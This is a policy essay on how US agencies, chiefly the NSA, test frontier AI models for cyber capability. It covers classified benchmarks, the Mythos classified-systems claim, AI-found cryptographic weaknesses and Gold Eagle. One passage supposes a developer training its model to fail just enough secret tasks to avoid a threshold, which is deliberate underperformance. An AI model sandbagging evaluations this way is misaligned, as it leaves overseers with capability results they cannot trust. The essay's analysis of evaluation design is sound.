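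In December, VandeHei (2026) reported in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows and sometimes slows them down. The administration had "rejected or pulled back several models", which VandeHei compared to "a secret regulatory regime". The article is mainly about AI and encryption, and it does not name the models or explain how officials could reject them without a licensing power. A developer might give way because it wants government contracts, remembers what happened to Fable 5, or agrees with the NSA about the danger. The claim is plausible, but outsiders cannot tell whether the models were dangerous.

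VandeHei also writes that the NSA is the only federal agency with the skill and staff to test top models. CAISI's 40 evaluations suggest that it has the skill too. The claim about staff is more convincing. CAISI's budget is $10 million a year, while tens of thousands of people work at the NSA's Fort Meade compound, though presumably only a few of them test AI models.

### The Mythos test on classified systems

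The best-known result of secret testing became public almost by accident, at a Senate banking committee hearing on 11 June. Senator Mark Warner, who was in a position to know as vice-chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee, said that Mythos "broke into almost all of our classified systems" in hours, not weeks. He attributed this to General Joshua Rudd, who heads the NSA and the military's Cyber Command.

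On 23 June an unnamed official gave Finley a more modest account. The official said that Anthropic and the intelligence agencies had jointly tested the model through Project Glasswing, and that it had identified certain vulnerabilities within hours but had not necessarily exploited them in that time. The NSA and Anthropic declined to comment. The Next Web (2026) stressed that this was an exercise, not an outside intrusion, and that nobody claimed it had compromised a real system.

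The two accounts could describe the same results. Suppose the agencies tested ten systems, and the model found at least one flaw in nine of them but gained control of only two. Someone summarising the test from memory might confuse finding flaws with breaking in, and say the model had got into almost all of them. The model may also have exploited most of the flaws a day later, since the official's denial covered only the first few hours.

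The official's version fits the public evidence better, since Mythos Preview had found flaws in Linux that it could not turn into a working remote exploit. It is also more specific, and a person correcting a senator has some reason to be careful with words. But it comes from one anonymous source, who might have wanted to reassure the public about the security of secret networks.

To measure uplift, an assessor would need more than a full account of what the model did. They would need to know how many systems the agencies chose, whether the model started with a user's account or the source code, and whether anyone was defending the systems. The agencies would also have to say how the NSA's own testers did against the same systems in the same number of hours. If the testers also found flaws in nine out of ten, the model's success would mostly reflect how weak the systems were.

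The agencies presumably know all this, but they have a good reason not to publish it, because a list of flaws in classified systems would help foreign spies. They could still have published the number of systems and the share that the model entered, ideally after fixing the flaws. Without those numbers, people have repeated a claim about break-ins that may be true only of vulnerabilities.

### What secrecy protects

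Testers can reuse a benchmark that stays secret, but not the tasks from a live contest. The NSA could give every new model the same tasks for years and measure how much the models improved, replacing only the tasks based on flaws that others had since found.

A secret threshold is harder to game. Suppose models count as covered if they solve half of the tasks. A developer that knew the tasks and wanted to avoid the label could train its model to fail just enough of them while leaving it able to do similar things elsewhere. But an honest developer that can't see the threshold can't tell whether a planned release is likely to cross it, which makes the framework harder to join in good faith.

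Detailed results might also guide attackers. If a test showed that one model was unusually good at breaking a certain make of industrial controller, foreign spies would know which model to steal and what to do with it. The graders' notes could reveal even more. An operator who marks a model down for setting off an alarm has to know how to avoid it, and a rival could learn from the comment.

These are strong reasons to keep the tasks, the grading notes and the most detailed results secret, but much weaker reasons to hide overall scores. UK AISI has published how often named models complete its simulated attacks. An attacker could probably do little with those scores beyond choosing the better model, and customers can usually work out which model is better without them.

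### What secrecy costs

Because the NSA's tests are classified, hardly anyone outside the government can find mistakes in them. In the public case where other researchers raised a model's score from 40% to 92%, the original testers would have wrongly cleared the model if the threshold for coverage had been 60%. NSA staff may be better than most at getting high scores from a model, but they can't know how much higher a score someone else would have gotten.

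Chance alone can produce wrong labels. Suppose the benchmark has 50 independent tasks and a model is covered if it solves at least 25. A model with a true success rate of 45% should not be covered, yet it would solve at least 25 tasks in about 28% of tests. A developer might reasonably ask for a second run after such a close result, but would not know it was close if it saw only the label.

Tech Policy Press' *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* criticises combining a classified benchmark with a final decision by the NSA director. In Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan Liu objects that the same official sets the standard and applies it, so nobody with the right expertise can catch errors. That slightly overstates the director's formal power, because the NSA builds the benchmark with the Treasury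 and CISA. But if the NSA supplies most of the secret material and expertise, the other two may find it hard to disagree with it.

How much outside checking a test needs depends on how officials use the result. Officially, the label leads only to voluntary access, so a mistaken label causes a developer some embarrassment and perhaps some delay. If officials also use the tests to reject models, as VandeHei reports, the developer needs a way to challenge the evidence. Missing a dangerous model could be much worse for everyone else, who also have no way to challenge the evidence.

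The NSA also has a stake in the outcome, because it uses vulnerabilities as well as warning of them. If a model can find many of the flaws the agency has secretly stockpiled, releasing the model threatens that stockpile, so the agency has a reason to delay the release even if defenders would benefit. The NSA could also use its early access to look for new flaws and keep some of them secret. The order does not say whether such flaws must go through the VEP.

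Nobody has shown that the NSA has misused the framework like this, and the order requires the NSA's director to consult CISA, whose job is defence. The agency's tests are also worth having because of what it knows from its offensive work. Ian Levy made a related argument for keeping Britain's cyber defenders inside GCHQ, but Britain's disclosure decisions have an outside overseer. The order provides no comparable oversight for the American benchmark.

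Moving the tests to a civilian body would not automatically make them independent. CAISI's staff now report informally to the White House, and critics told the Associated Press that officials might alter or play down findings to please the technology industry. Others thought being closer to the president might bring the centre more money. The Brennan Center's *Trump’s Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) argues more broadly that cuts to agencies and the administration's openness to outside interests undermine trust in its oversight of AI. Publishing the results would at least let outsiders check for this kind of pressure, whichever body ran the tests.

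### Proposals for using both

Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, asked the administration on 26 June to let the NSA and CAISI work together and to let CAISI publish as much as possible. In his letter (Office of Senator Budd, 2026), he praises the NSA's expertise and argues that open findings help other researchers build better tests. He also points out that CAISI's reports on DeepSeek warned businesses about security weaknesses in Chinese models. Budd does not say who should decide what is safe to publish. If the NSA decides, it will probably withhold too much, because it would be blamed for a leak but get little credit for a useful report.

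The Federation of American Scientists proposes keeping the benchmark classified but adding outside assessors. Liu suggests using four existing federally funded research centres, at MITRE, the Institute for Defense Analyses, the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and Carnegie Mellon University, because they have secure buildings and technical staff and don't depend on AI developers for money. Government agencies would still make the final decision. NIST, after consulting the NSA and CISA, would publish the criteria for becoming a trusted partner, so that a rejected company could see why officials had turned it down.

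This plan would deal with honest mistakes better than with conflicts of interest. An assessor who can read the tasks could find faulty ones, repeat the test with better tools and report how uncertain the score was. But all four centres work under contract to the Defense Department, which the NSA belongs to, and may hesitate to embarrass a customer. Their work would also take time, and 30 days is already short for testing a model, checking the test and hearing a developer's objections. The plan would be stronger if the assessors could send their disagreements to Congress.

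Britain links its two kinds of tester more closely than the United States does. UK AISI is part of the government's technology department, and the NCSC is part of GCHQ. When the government renamed the institute in February 2025, it said the institute would draw on the NCSC's expertise. UK AISI has continued to publish the scores of named American models. Its budget is about eight times CAISI's, so it can also afford more testing.

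Publishing is easier for UK AISI partly because less depends on its results. It does not label models on the government's behalf, so it has no secret threshold to protect. It still relies on American companies for early access, and outsiders can't tell how much GCHQ's knowledge has influenced its tests. But outsiders can compare its scores with their own. When a model completes one of its simulated attacks, they can also find out how many attempts it took and that nobody was defending the network.

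## Codebreaking, where agencies were once decades ahead

Estimates of how far agencies are ahead of everyone else are usually based on leaks and guesses. Codebreaking offers better evidence, because in a few cases both the secret discovery and the public one have known dates. In 2026, AI developers made discoveries in this field, and the NSA acted on them.

### Flaws in programs and weaknesses in mathematics

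A cipher is a recipe for scrambling a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. Programs carry out the recipe, and a programmer can make a mistake in the program even when the recipe is sound. Heartbleed was such a mistake in OpenSSL, and a patch fixed it.

A mathematical weakness in a cipher affects every program that implements the cipher correctly. Patching those programs can't fix it, so users have to switch to a different cipher, which can take years because the equipment at both ends has to change. Switching doesn't protect messages that a spy has already recorded and can decrypt later.

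Ciphers usually fail gradually. Cryptographers measure a cipher's strength by the number of steps the best known attack needs, usually written as a power of two. An attack that needs 2⁶⁴ steps takes twice as long as one that needs 2⁶³, so a small change in the exponent matters a lot.

### The length of past leads

Older ciphers use one key for both locking and unlocking, so the two sides must share a secret before they can exchange messages securely. Public-key cryptography removes that need. Anyone can lock a message with a published key, but only the owner of the matching private key can unlock it. James Ellis of GCHQ showed in 1970 that this was possible, and his colleague Clifford Cocks found a practical method in 1973. Researchers in the United States later came up with the idea and the method independently.

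| Discovery | Known in secret | Published by outsiders | Lead | When the secret came out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The idea of public-key encryption | GCHQ, January 1970 | November 1976 | Almost 7 years | December 1997 |
| The method now called RSA | GCHQ, November 1973 | 1977 | 3 to 4 years | December 1997 |
| Differential cryptanalysis | IBM and the NSA, by 1974 | 1990 | At least 16 years | 1994 |
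| A weakness in the first version of SHA | NSA, by 1995 | 1998 | At least 3 years | 1995, without details |

GCHQ kept Ellis's idea secret for almost 28 years, but its lead lasted only until 1976. The dates for GCHQ's work come from its own internal papers, which it released in 1997, a month after Ellis died.

The lead was much longer in differential cryptanalysis, in which an attacker encrypts pairs of messages that differ in a chosen way and looks for patterns in how the results differ. Those patterns can reveal the key. IBM's designers knew of the attack when they created the Data Encryption Standard (DES), which became the US government's standard cipher in 1977. The NSA had advised on the design, and nobody would explain how the designers had chosen its scrambling tables, so critics suspected a hidden weakness. When the Israeli cryptographers Eli Biham and Adi Shamir published the attack,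 they found that DES resisted it unusually well. IBM's Don Coppersmith confirmed in 1994 that the team had designed DES to resist the attack and, after talking to the NSA, had kept this secret to protect an American advantage.

That is unusually strong evidence, because the tables had been public since the 1970s and nobody could have altered them afterwards. The NSA may have known the technique before IBM did, so the true lead could be closer to 20 years.

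The fourth case is SHA, which reduces a file to a short fingerprint. The NSA replaced the first version in 1995 without saying what was wrong with it. Three years later, two French researchers published an attack that worked on the first version but not on its replacement.

The agencies' lead had gaps too. In 1993, Mitsuru Matsui of Mitsubishi published another attack, linear cryptanalysis. DES resists it much less well, which suggests that its designers hadn't thought of it. Like the record of captured hacking tools, the table leaves out anything still secret.

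### HAWK

Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude*, published on 28 July 2026, reports two attacks that Mythos Preview developed. The model had already found flaws in encryption software, but these attacks were on the underlying mathematics.

One was on HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme, which is a way to prove who sent a message. NIST was considering it in a competition for signatures that would resist quantum computers, which could break much of today's public-key cryptography if built at sufficient scale. HAWK had survived two years of expert review. Its security depends on a hard problem about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Mythos Preview found a symmetry in the grid of a kind that earlier work had proved would help an attacker, though that work had not shown whether an attacker could find one.

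The attack halves HAWK's effective key strength, so its keys would have to be twice as long to give the same security. That would remove much of the reason for choosing it. For the small version, HAWK-256, the expected number of steps to recover a key fell from 2⁶⁴ to 2³⁸. A machine that does a billion steps a second would need about five minutes instead of 585 years. Larger versions are still impractical to attack.

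The person running the project knew theoretical computer science but was not an expert in lattice cryptography, and mostly gave advice on project management, such as how to keep track of ideas. Several copies of the model did the mathematics. One dismissed the crucial idea as infeasible before another worked out how to use it. The work took about 60 hours and cost roughly $100,000 at Anthropic's customer prices.

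### Seven rounds of AES

The second attack was on a reduced version of the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES), the most widely used cipher of the older, single-key kind. AES-128 scrambles data in ten rounds, and researchers attack versions with fewer rounds to measure its safety margin. The best previous attack of this type on seven rounds had to try 256 values at one stage. Mythos Preview devised a calculation, which it called the Möbius Bridge, that gives the same result whichever value is right, so the attacker can skip the guess. The calculation is slower than the one it replaces, but skipping the guess, along with some other savings, makes the whole attack 200 to 800 times faster.

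The attack is still infeasible in practice because the attacker would have to get the victim to encrypt 2¹⁰⁵ messages of the attacker's choice, a number with 32 digits. The real cipher also has three more rounds than the version attacked. HAWK was a candidate, so neither result affected any system in use.

A researcher built the software that let Claude work on AES autonomously, then sent it only a few messages. Most were encouragement, because Claude had insisted that nobody could improve on the existing attacks and kept looking for something easier. A tester who accepted its first answer would have concluded that it couldn't do this kind of work. Claude found the main idea after about a week. Two Anthropic researchers, neither an expert in cryptography, then needed nearly a month to convince themselves that the attack was correct.

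That delay would matter less to an attacker, who mainly wants attacks that are practical to run. Such attacks are easy to check by choosing a random key and seeing whether the attack recovers it. Mythos Preview found such an attack on 13 of the 24 rounds of LEA, a standard cipher for low-power devices, though the full cipher is unaffected. The best published attack on 13 rounds needed 2⁹⁸ pairs of messages, while the new one needed fewer than 2³⁰ messages and ran in under an hour on a desktop computer.

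Ellen Boehm of Keyfactor, which sells tools for managing cryptography, told CyberScoop that the HAWK result proved NIST's review process was working. The process did catch the weakness before anyone relied on HAWK. But human reviewers had missed it for two years, and experts have examined many of the ciphers already in use far less closely than HAWK.

### From the summer to 6 December

The discoveries that alarmed the government came from unreleased models. VandeHei reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the NSA and CAISI that they were progressing much faster than expected on mathematics that could help break encryption. The companies had not broken it, but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. The administration asked them to pause.

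*NSA weights restrictions on AI code-breaking work*, a Reuters article in The Jerusalem Post, cites a source who dates Anthropic's pause to October, and says that Google's work nearly stopped in November. On 30 November, The Information's *OpenAI Tells Researchers to Steer Clear of Cryptography-Breaking Math* reported that OpenAI's research chief, Mark Chen, had given staff a similar instruction. Faisal's (2026) *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* adds that the NSA wanted any further work confined to a small team that coordinated with the agency.

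On 2 December the NSA urged the owners and suppliers of national security systems to immediately speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography, newer methods built on different mathematics that should withstand quantum computers. The agency said AI companies had told the government about discoveries affecting some cryptography in use. But in a joint statement, the NSA, CISA and the White House's cyber office said that recent advances did not present "an immediate and widespread threat" (Otto, 2026, *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*).

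Others differed in how worried they sounded. Eight technology companies, including Apple and Microsoft, told organisations to switch as soon as possible. *Anthropic and OpenAI speed up plans for new security to 2027* (Ma, 2026) quotes Cloudflare's chief executive, Matthew Prince, who had been briefed, calling the matter "a big deal". Britain's NCSC recommended a "measured approach" for most users.

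Some early coverage wrongly linked the warning to papers Anthropic had published that week that slightly weakened the theory behind two of the new post-quantum standards. In a joint statement on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said that their researchers had separately found different weaknesses, which do not affect the post-quantum standards. They had reported these to the government, which referred to them in its 2 December announcement. Both companies now plan to move their own systems to post-quantum cryptography by mid-2027, several years early. They are withholding their methods and the exact dates of their discoveries.

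The next day Reuters reported that the NSA was considering further restrictions. It might require security clearances for sensitive cryptography work at AI companies, and require that the agency see any significant finding first. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the government was right to make such decisions. The joint statement was less supportive, and cited the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's argument that slowing legitimate research won't stop adversaries from finding the same things.

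### What might be weak

Neither the companies nor the government has named the affected cryptography. CyberScoop's *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’* (2026) notes that nobody has said whether the discoveries break it or only weaken some of the assumptions behind it.

Outsiders have tried to infer what the NSA knows about codebreaking from its advice. In *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, Valsorda (2026), a cryptography engineer, concludes that 256-bit elliptic curves are probably broken or much weaker than people thought. Browsers and messaging apps widely use public-key cryptography based on elliptic curves. Valsorda points out that the advice still accepts RSA and a larger curve, P-384, for some purposes until organisations can switch.

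Hurst (2026), in *Why the NSA wants you to hurry*, is less sure, because earlier NSA guidance already named P-384 and RSA with keys of at least 3,072 bits. The new advice would probably have included the same choices whether or not anyone had found an attack.

The cost of an attack matters as much as its target. If recovering one key took $50 million of computing, only the best-funded states would benefit, and only against a few people, whereas at $500 criminals could impersonate banks. The public statements are compatible with either cost, though "no immediate threat" would be an odd description of a $500 attack.

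### Did the NSA already know?

The companies produced knowledge that the government acted on, and both sides say so. This is the reverse of what happened with DES, when the NSA knew more and a company kept quiet at its request. But the NSA may already have known what the companies found.

Wang (2026), in *Did AI rediscover a cryptographic attack NSA had known since 2015?*, suspects that the agency had found a resource-intensive but usable attack on smaller elliptic curves and stopped keeping it secret only once AI could find it too. In 2015 the NSA dropped the 256-bit curve P-256 from its approved list and insisted on P-384, while accepting RSA at a lower security level. It also told suppliers that had not yet adopted elliptic curves not to spend much on doing so.

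This kind of reasoning would have been right about DES, where an unexplained design choice reflected secret knowledge. It is weaker here because the 2015 list also dropped the smaller versions of AES and SHA, and nobody takes that as a sign that the NSA had broken them. The agency may have wanted a wider safety margin. It accepted RSA because older systems that used it were lasting longer than expected, and it said it discouraged moving to elliptic curves because of the threat from quantum computers.

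Suppose a reader starts out thinking it equally likely that the NSA did or didn't know of an attack on P-256. Assume also that the agency would certainly have dropped P-256 if it knew of one, and would have had a 50% chance of dropping it otherwise. The 2015 decision then raises the chance that it knew from 50% to 67%, which is far from proof.

VandeHei's account suggests that the NSA did not already have such an attack. The companies' progress "spooked the NSA", and the agency issued its warning sooner than they had expected. But an agency that had been using such an attack for years would also be alarmed to learn that three companies were close to finding it. The table compares how well the main public and secret evidence fits each explanation.

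| Evidence | If the NSA already knew | If it learned in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| It dropped P-256 in 2015 | It was protecting its own side | It wanted a wider margin |
| It asked the companies to pause | It was protecting a source of intelligence | It needed time to understand the problem |
| It still accepts P-384 for now | It had years to check that the attack doesn't extend to larger curves | It repeated its existing advice |
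| Internal papers from before 2026 | They describe the weakness | They don't mention it, or treat the cipher as sound |
| Its first response to the companies | It could judge the reports almost at once | Its mathematicians had to check them from the beginning |

Only the last two rows would do much to settle the question, and both are secret. The agency might also have had partial knowledge, such as a slower version of the attack that the models improved, or one company's discovery but not the other's. The joint statement doesn't make clear whether the two companies found the same weaknesses.

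In July Anthropic published its papers, and the code for its work on HAWK, so anyone could check them. It also asked what researchers should do if a model found a weakness in cryptography that people relied on. By December its answer was to tell the government and keep the details secret, as an agency would. Secrecy has a good reason, since publishing the attack before people can switch to safer cryptography would help anyone who has recorded their messages. But it also means outsiders can't check the discoveries or tell how much of the work the models did.

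Keeping the dates secret is harder to justify. The NSA might one day release its old papers, as GCHQ did in 1997, but nobody could calculate how far ahead it had been without knowing when the companies made their discoveries. The companies could publish cryptographic fingerprints of their reports now, as Anthropic did for software flaws it had not disclosed. That would at least prove the reports existed by December 2026.

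## How agency knowledge reaches AI developers and civilian evaluators

The companies that found the cryptographic weaknesses told the government about them. A developer that wants to test its models on the things state hackers struggle with needs information from the government instead. It can hire former agency staff, or an agency can share information with it officially. Hiring is usually simpler, but former staff have to keep the most specific things they know to themselves.

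### From agencies to companies

Dave Aitel is a former NSA computer scientist who founded the security company Immunity and joined OpenAI in 2024, according to Lawfare's *Dave Aitel*. Immunity sold a collection of working exploits that customers used to test their own networks. OpenAI's *Introducing Aardvark* lists Aitel among the contributors to Aardvark, an AI agent that finds vulnerabilities. In March 2026, Aitel (2026) announced his team's work in *OpenAI Codex Security* and asked the readers of his mailing list to try the company's new security tool. He also challenged them to write a flaw that an attacker could realistically exploit and a person could spot. Setting that challenge requires a good sense of what real flaws look like, but it doesn't require secret knowledge.

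Other agency staff went into cyber defence. Robert M. Lee, who had worked at the NSA, co-founded Dragos, which protects industrial equipment. Ian Levy, who had defended keeping Britain's NCSC inside GCHQ, left the NCSC in 2022 and later joined Amazon, which develops AI models.

Former senior officials know whom to call at an agency and what it might agree to share, but they are less likely to remember how long a particular exploit took to write. Paul Nakasone, who ran the NSA and Cyber Command until early 2024, joined OpenAI's board and its safety and security committee that June, as Fortune (2024) reported. When Anthropic announced a national security advisory council in August 2025, its members included Dave Luber, a former NSA cybersecurity director, and David Cohen, a former deputy director of the CIA. The council's job is partly commercial, since it also helps Anthropic find uses for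 its models in the US government and its allies, according to ExecutiveBiz.

It is unclear how many agency hackers have moved to AI developers. The nearest published figures, from the job-data company Revelio Labs, cover jobs in catching insiders who steal or leak secrets. Huxiu's *年薪百万，硅谷大厂急招反内鬼专家* (2026) reports that Anthropic had recruited for 33 such jobs in 2026, up from 14 the year before, and OpenAI for 22, up from nine. Some of these jobs may go to former spies, and *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI has apparently hired from the CIA. But former police officers can also do this work, and the figures would not count an NSA exploit writer hired to test models.

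### What former staff can pass on

The best-known cautionary example of such moves is Project Raven, which Reuters revealed in January 2019. More than a dozen former American intelligence staff had hacked for the United Arab Emirates, first through an American contractor and later through the Emirati company DarkMatter. Their targets included journalists, human rights activists and foreign officials as well as suspected terrorists. One of their tools, Karma, could break into an iPhone once an operator entered its owner's phone number or email address.

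The Emirates had bought Karma from a foreign supplier, according to Reuters, so the Americans' main contribution was probably their knowledge of how to choose targets, run operations and train others. Peter Williams, by contrast, sold the tools themselves. In 2021 three of the Americans agreed to pay almost $1.7 million to resolve charges of breaking hacking and export laws. Prosecutors treated their help as a military service that needed a licence, whether or not it involved classified information. In 2022 Congress restricted former intelligence staff from working for most foreign governments for 30 months after leaving sensitive jobs.

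An American AI developer is a very different employer, but it gains similar knowledge by hiring a former operator. The operator can tell the developer that a test's network is unrealistically quiet, or that a step the test's designers consider hard is routine. The operator no longer has access to current exploits, target lists or intercepted messages, and can't legally describe the ones they remember.

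American staff with access to classified information sign an agreement that binds them for life. Intelligence staff must also submit any writing about their work to their agency for prepublication review. In 1980 the Supreme Court made Frank Snepp, a former CIA officer, give up his earnings from a book he had published without review, although the government did not claim in court that the book contained secrets. In Britain, current and former intelligence staff commit a crime if they disclose information from their work without permission, even if the disclosure does no harm.

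These duties also apply to conversations in the office. A former NSA operator who helps design a test can suggest a task but may be unable to explain why it matters. This is a small problem if the company can try the task and see whether it separates skilled hackers from unskilled ones, but a bigger one if the advice concerns a foreign unit that only the agency has watched. A careful person may also avoid any subject close to a secret, so the company may get the least help on the subjects the agency knows best.

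Some of this knowledge ages quickly. Based on RAND's data, about half of the secret flaws someone knew when leaving an agency would be public after five years, and mass AI scanning would expose them faster. Aitel founded Immunity in 2002, so hardly any flaw he saw at the NSA is likely to be both secret and useful now. Habits such as checking what an alarm will record before touching a machine stay useful much longer.

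Someone who left an agency in 2023 may still be a good judge of how long a task takes a skilled person without AI, which is the baseline for an uplift estimate. But they may badly misjudge how long the task takes a state team that has used AI every day since.

### How a classified fact gets out

When an agency analyst thinks a fact would help an AI developer, the office that collected it must first agree to share it, because that office knows what could expose the source. Someone then rewrites the fact to remove who was involved, when it happened and how the agency found out. American agencies call this more shareable version a "tearline", after the line on a report below which a reader could tear off the page and pass it on. Officials then decide who may see it and how.

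The table compares the main channels. The times are rough, since agencies rarely publish them.

| Channel | Who may receive the information | How long it takes | What is lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declassified or reworded summary | A chosen group, or everyone | Days in an emergency, otherwise weeks or months | The source, most figures and often the attacker's name |
| Cleared staff in a secure room | People with a clearance who need that fact | Months to clear someone, then hours | Little, but they can't tell colleagues |
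| Briefing | Chosen executives or experts | Days or weeks | Documents and most of the detail |
| NSA's Cybersecurity Collaboration Center | Mostly defence contractors and companies that serve them | Days or weeks | Anything that can't leave classified systems |
| Test results without the test items | The model's developer | Up to 30 days of early access, plus any time for grading | Which tasks the model passed and why |
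| Treasury-led clearinghouse | Software makers, infrastructure operators and agencies | Possibly weeks or months | How the finder came to look there |

The NCSC's 2024 forecast was a useful reworded summary of agency knowledge, but a developer could hardly have designed a test from the 2026 Five Eyes statement.

Cleared staff can learn much more, but a company can't grant clearances to its own employees. The government or an approved contractor must sponsor them, and the company usually needs a secure room for the documents. OpenAI's advertisement for a senior investigator now asks for an existing US clearance, according to Huxiu. Even a cleared investigator can see only what an agency decides that person needs. An investigator who learns from classified information that a test is too easy may not be allowed to tell the uncleared engineer who wrote it.

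Agencies also have to worry that a secret could leak after they share it. Huxiu reports that someone found a recording device wrapped in toilet paper behind the television in an OpenAI executive meeting room this autumn. It also reports that testers took 12 hours to reach Anthropic's meeting notes and pay data through another company's system. An agency might reasonably want better security at either company before telling it about a source inside a foreign unit.

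Briefings avoid some of the delay. In 2013 the FBI gave scores of bank executives temporary clearances so it could brief them on attacks against their websites. A briefing can get a company to act quickly, but attendees may be unable to explain the decision to their own staff. Matthew Prince of Cloudflare had much the same problem after his briefing on the cryptographic discoveries.

The NSA's Cybersecurity Collaboration Center works mostly with unclassified information, from a building outside the agency's security fence. The agency's AI Security Center began as part of it. Because the Collaboration Center mainly serves companies that do defence work, a developer that loses its Pentagon contracts might also lose this channel.

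Test results could be the most useful information a developer gets from the NSA because they concern its own model, but their usefulness depends on how detailed they are. If a model solves 20 of 40 secret tasks, the total alone gives its developer little to work on. If the NSA adds that the model solved nine of the ten tasks on staying hidden but only 11 of the other 30, the developer can build its own tests of stealth without seeing the secret tasks. Executive Order 14409 would allow the NSA to share either the total alone or the breakdown. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) points out that the government could also widen or narrow its review without telling the public. A developer whose new model passed the threshold might then not know whether this was because the model had improved or because the government had changed the threshold.

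### Gold Eagle

The order gave the Treasury 30 days to form the clearinghouse and required it to consult the NSA, among other agencies. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* gives the deadline as 2 July. The clearinghouse launched as Gold Eagle on 14 July. The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities* reports that it is based in the Treasury, with support from the Pentagon, the Department of Homeland Security and CISA.

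Anyone can report a vulnerability to Gold Eagle, anonymously if they wish, according to Steptoe's *Gold Eagle AI-Powered Vulnerability Coordination and Remediation Platform Takes Flight*. Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute runs VINCE, the system that receives the reports. Software sorts and ranks them, and analysts at the institute's coordination centre decide which to take to the maker of the affected product. *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026), by lawyers at Wiley, adds that Gold Eagle also passes checked information to agencies and infrastructure operators. Gold Eagle doesn't replace ordinary disclosure, and companies still report break-ins elsewhere.

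An agency could use this system to disclose a flaw without revealing itself, because its report would look like any other. But Gold Eagle handles vulnerabilities and fixes. Its published description includes no obvious way to share tradecraft or what a foreign unit finds difficult, which is the knowledge AI testers most need from agencies.

Intelligence could still affect the order in which Gold Eagle tells people to fix flaws. Experts told Geller that the government's knowledge of hackers' intentions could help developers decide what to patch first. If an agency learns that a foreign unit is interested in a certain water pump, Gold Eagle could move a flaw in that pump up the list without explaining why. Foreign spies might notice if an unremarkable flaw suddenly became urgent, so this works best when several flaws move up together.

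Katie Moussouris doubts that a central list can suit everyone. In Luta Security's *Gold Eagle*, she argues that a hospital, a bank and a federal agency need it in different orders, because each knows what its own systems do. She told Geller that the analysts had too little money for a programme of this size, so reports could wait for weeks or months. That delay matters because Mandiant found in March that exploits appeared on average seven days before patches. A store of unpatched flaws is also an obvious target for spies. Luta Security recalls that CISA once left access keys for its cloud systems in a public code repository for six months.

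Some knowledge will go to the government. The Next Web's *The White House’s Gold Eagle wants to patch cyber flaws* reports that Anthropic agreed to join the Gold Eagle clearinghouse and to give officials its threat reports before publication. If the agencies compared those reports with intercepted messages, they could do what the developer and the agency did in the invented case of the 60 targets. The public descriptions of Gold Eagle include no promise to give Anthropic such a comparison in return.

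### Asking for a test without revealing the source

An invented example shows what each version of a secret leaves out. An agency reads the messages of a foreign unit that attacked 80 power companies last year. The unit got into 40 office networks but reached the equipment that controls the electricity at only two companies. Its officers complain that nobody on their staff understands that equipment. The agency wants AI developers to test whether their models would help the unit.

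The unit passes the first stage 50% of the time and the second only 5% of the time. If AI raised its success rate at the first stage to 90%, the unit would get into 72 offices and reach the control equipment at between three and four companies. If AI instead raised its success rate at the second stage to 40%, the unit would reach the equipment at 16 companies. A developer that spent all its testing effort on the first stage would therefore miss the stage where AI could help the unit more.

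The agency could write the fact in four ways:

- **For its own staff:** the unit's name, its targets, the two successes and the officers' complaints.
- **For cleared staff at developers:** a capable state team that gets into power companies' offices reaches the control equipment about one time in 20, because it lacks people who know the equipment.
- **For selected staff without clearances:** some state hackers who get into a power company's offices find it hard to reach the control equipment.
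- **For everyone:** developers should test whether models help attackers reach industrial equipment.

With the third version, a developer can build the right test but can't calculate uplift, because it doesn't know the 5% baseline. The agency can make the comparison instead. If the developer's model reaches the control equipment in 40% of runs on a realistic copy of a power company's network, the developer can send that figure to the agency, which can reply that the result is serious without revealing the baseline. The developer has to trust the reply, and the agency has to trust that the copy is realistic.

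Even a vague request can give the source away. If an agency that rarely asks for anything suddenly asks about control equipment, a spy at the developer might guess why. The agency could ask for tests of ten steps, nine of them as cover, but a team that divided 50 working days evenly would then spend only five on the step that matters. A public reason for the same request would be better cover. For example, Symantec argued long ago in its account of Stuxnet that the attackers needed detailed knowledge of the plant's equipment, so the agency could suggest a test based on that.

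Developers' response to the results could also warn the unit. If every American model began refusing questions about one make of controller, the unit might suspect that someone had read its messages. Refusing a broader set of questions would hide the reason better, but would also hinder engineers who maintain power stations.

This process takes time, and models may improve before it ends. Suppose the agency needs four weeks to approve the wording and the developers need six to build and run the tests. If the length of task that models can complete still doubles every 4.7 months, as UK AISI estimated in February, it grows by about 40% in those ten weeks. A developer would have to test its newest model again before relying on the answer.

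### The British route

In Britain this fact would reach AI developers and civilian evaluators by a shorter route. The NCSC's staff work with companies every day, so they are used to turning GCHQ's secrets into something they can share. In 2023 GCHQ's director, Anne Keast-Butler, joined the advisory board of the government taskforce that became UK AISI. The NCSC also vets company employees and borrows them part-time through a scheme called Industry 100.

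UK AISI could probably ask the NCSC whether a planned test was realistic and get a helpful answer without seeing the intelligence behind it. Its staff could then run the test on several developers' models without any company needing to know which official had suggested which task. American officials could do the same through CAISI, but CAISI's role is less secure and it is in a different department from the NSA.

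### Proposals for better exchange

On 4 October 2026 President Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" to coordinate the government's dealings with AI companies, infrastructure operators and civil society groups. *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges* (Geller, 2026) noted that CISA had no visible part in it. Experts later warned in *As the White House touts its AI task force* (Geller, 2026) that the group could therefore struggle to work with infrastructure operators. A single office could spare developers from guessing which agency to call, but it will be of limited use if CISA, which knows the power companies, isn't involved.

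Alex Stamos, security chief at the AI coding security company Corridor, told Geller that the government should instead give CISA back its staff and rebuild its relationships. Moussouris suggested measuring how quickly organisations fix flaws before and after Gold Eagle. Agencies could similarly measure the effect of sharing secrets with AI testers by recording how many of their suggestions led to a new test, and how many of those tests found something the developer had missed.

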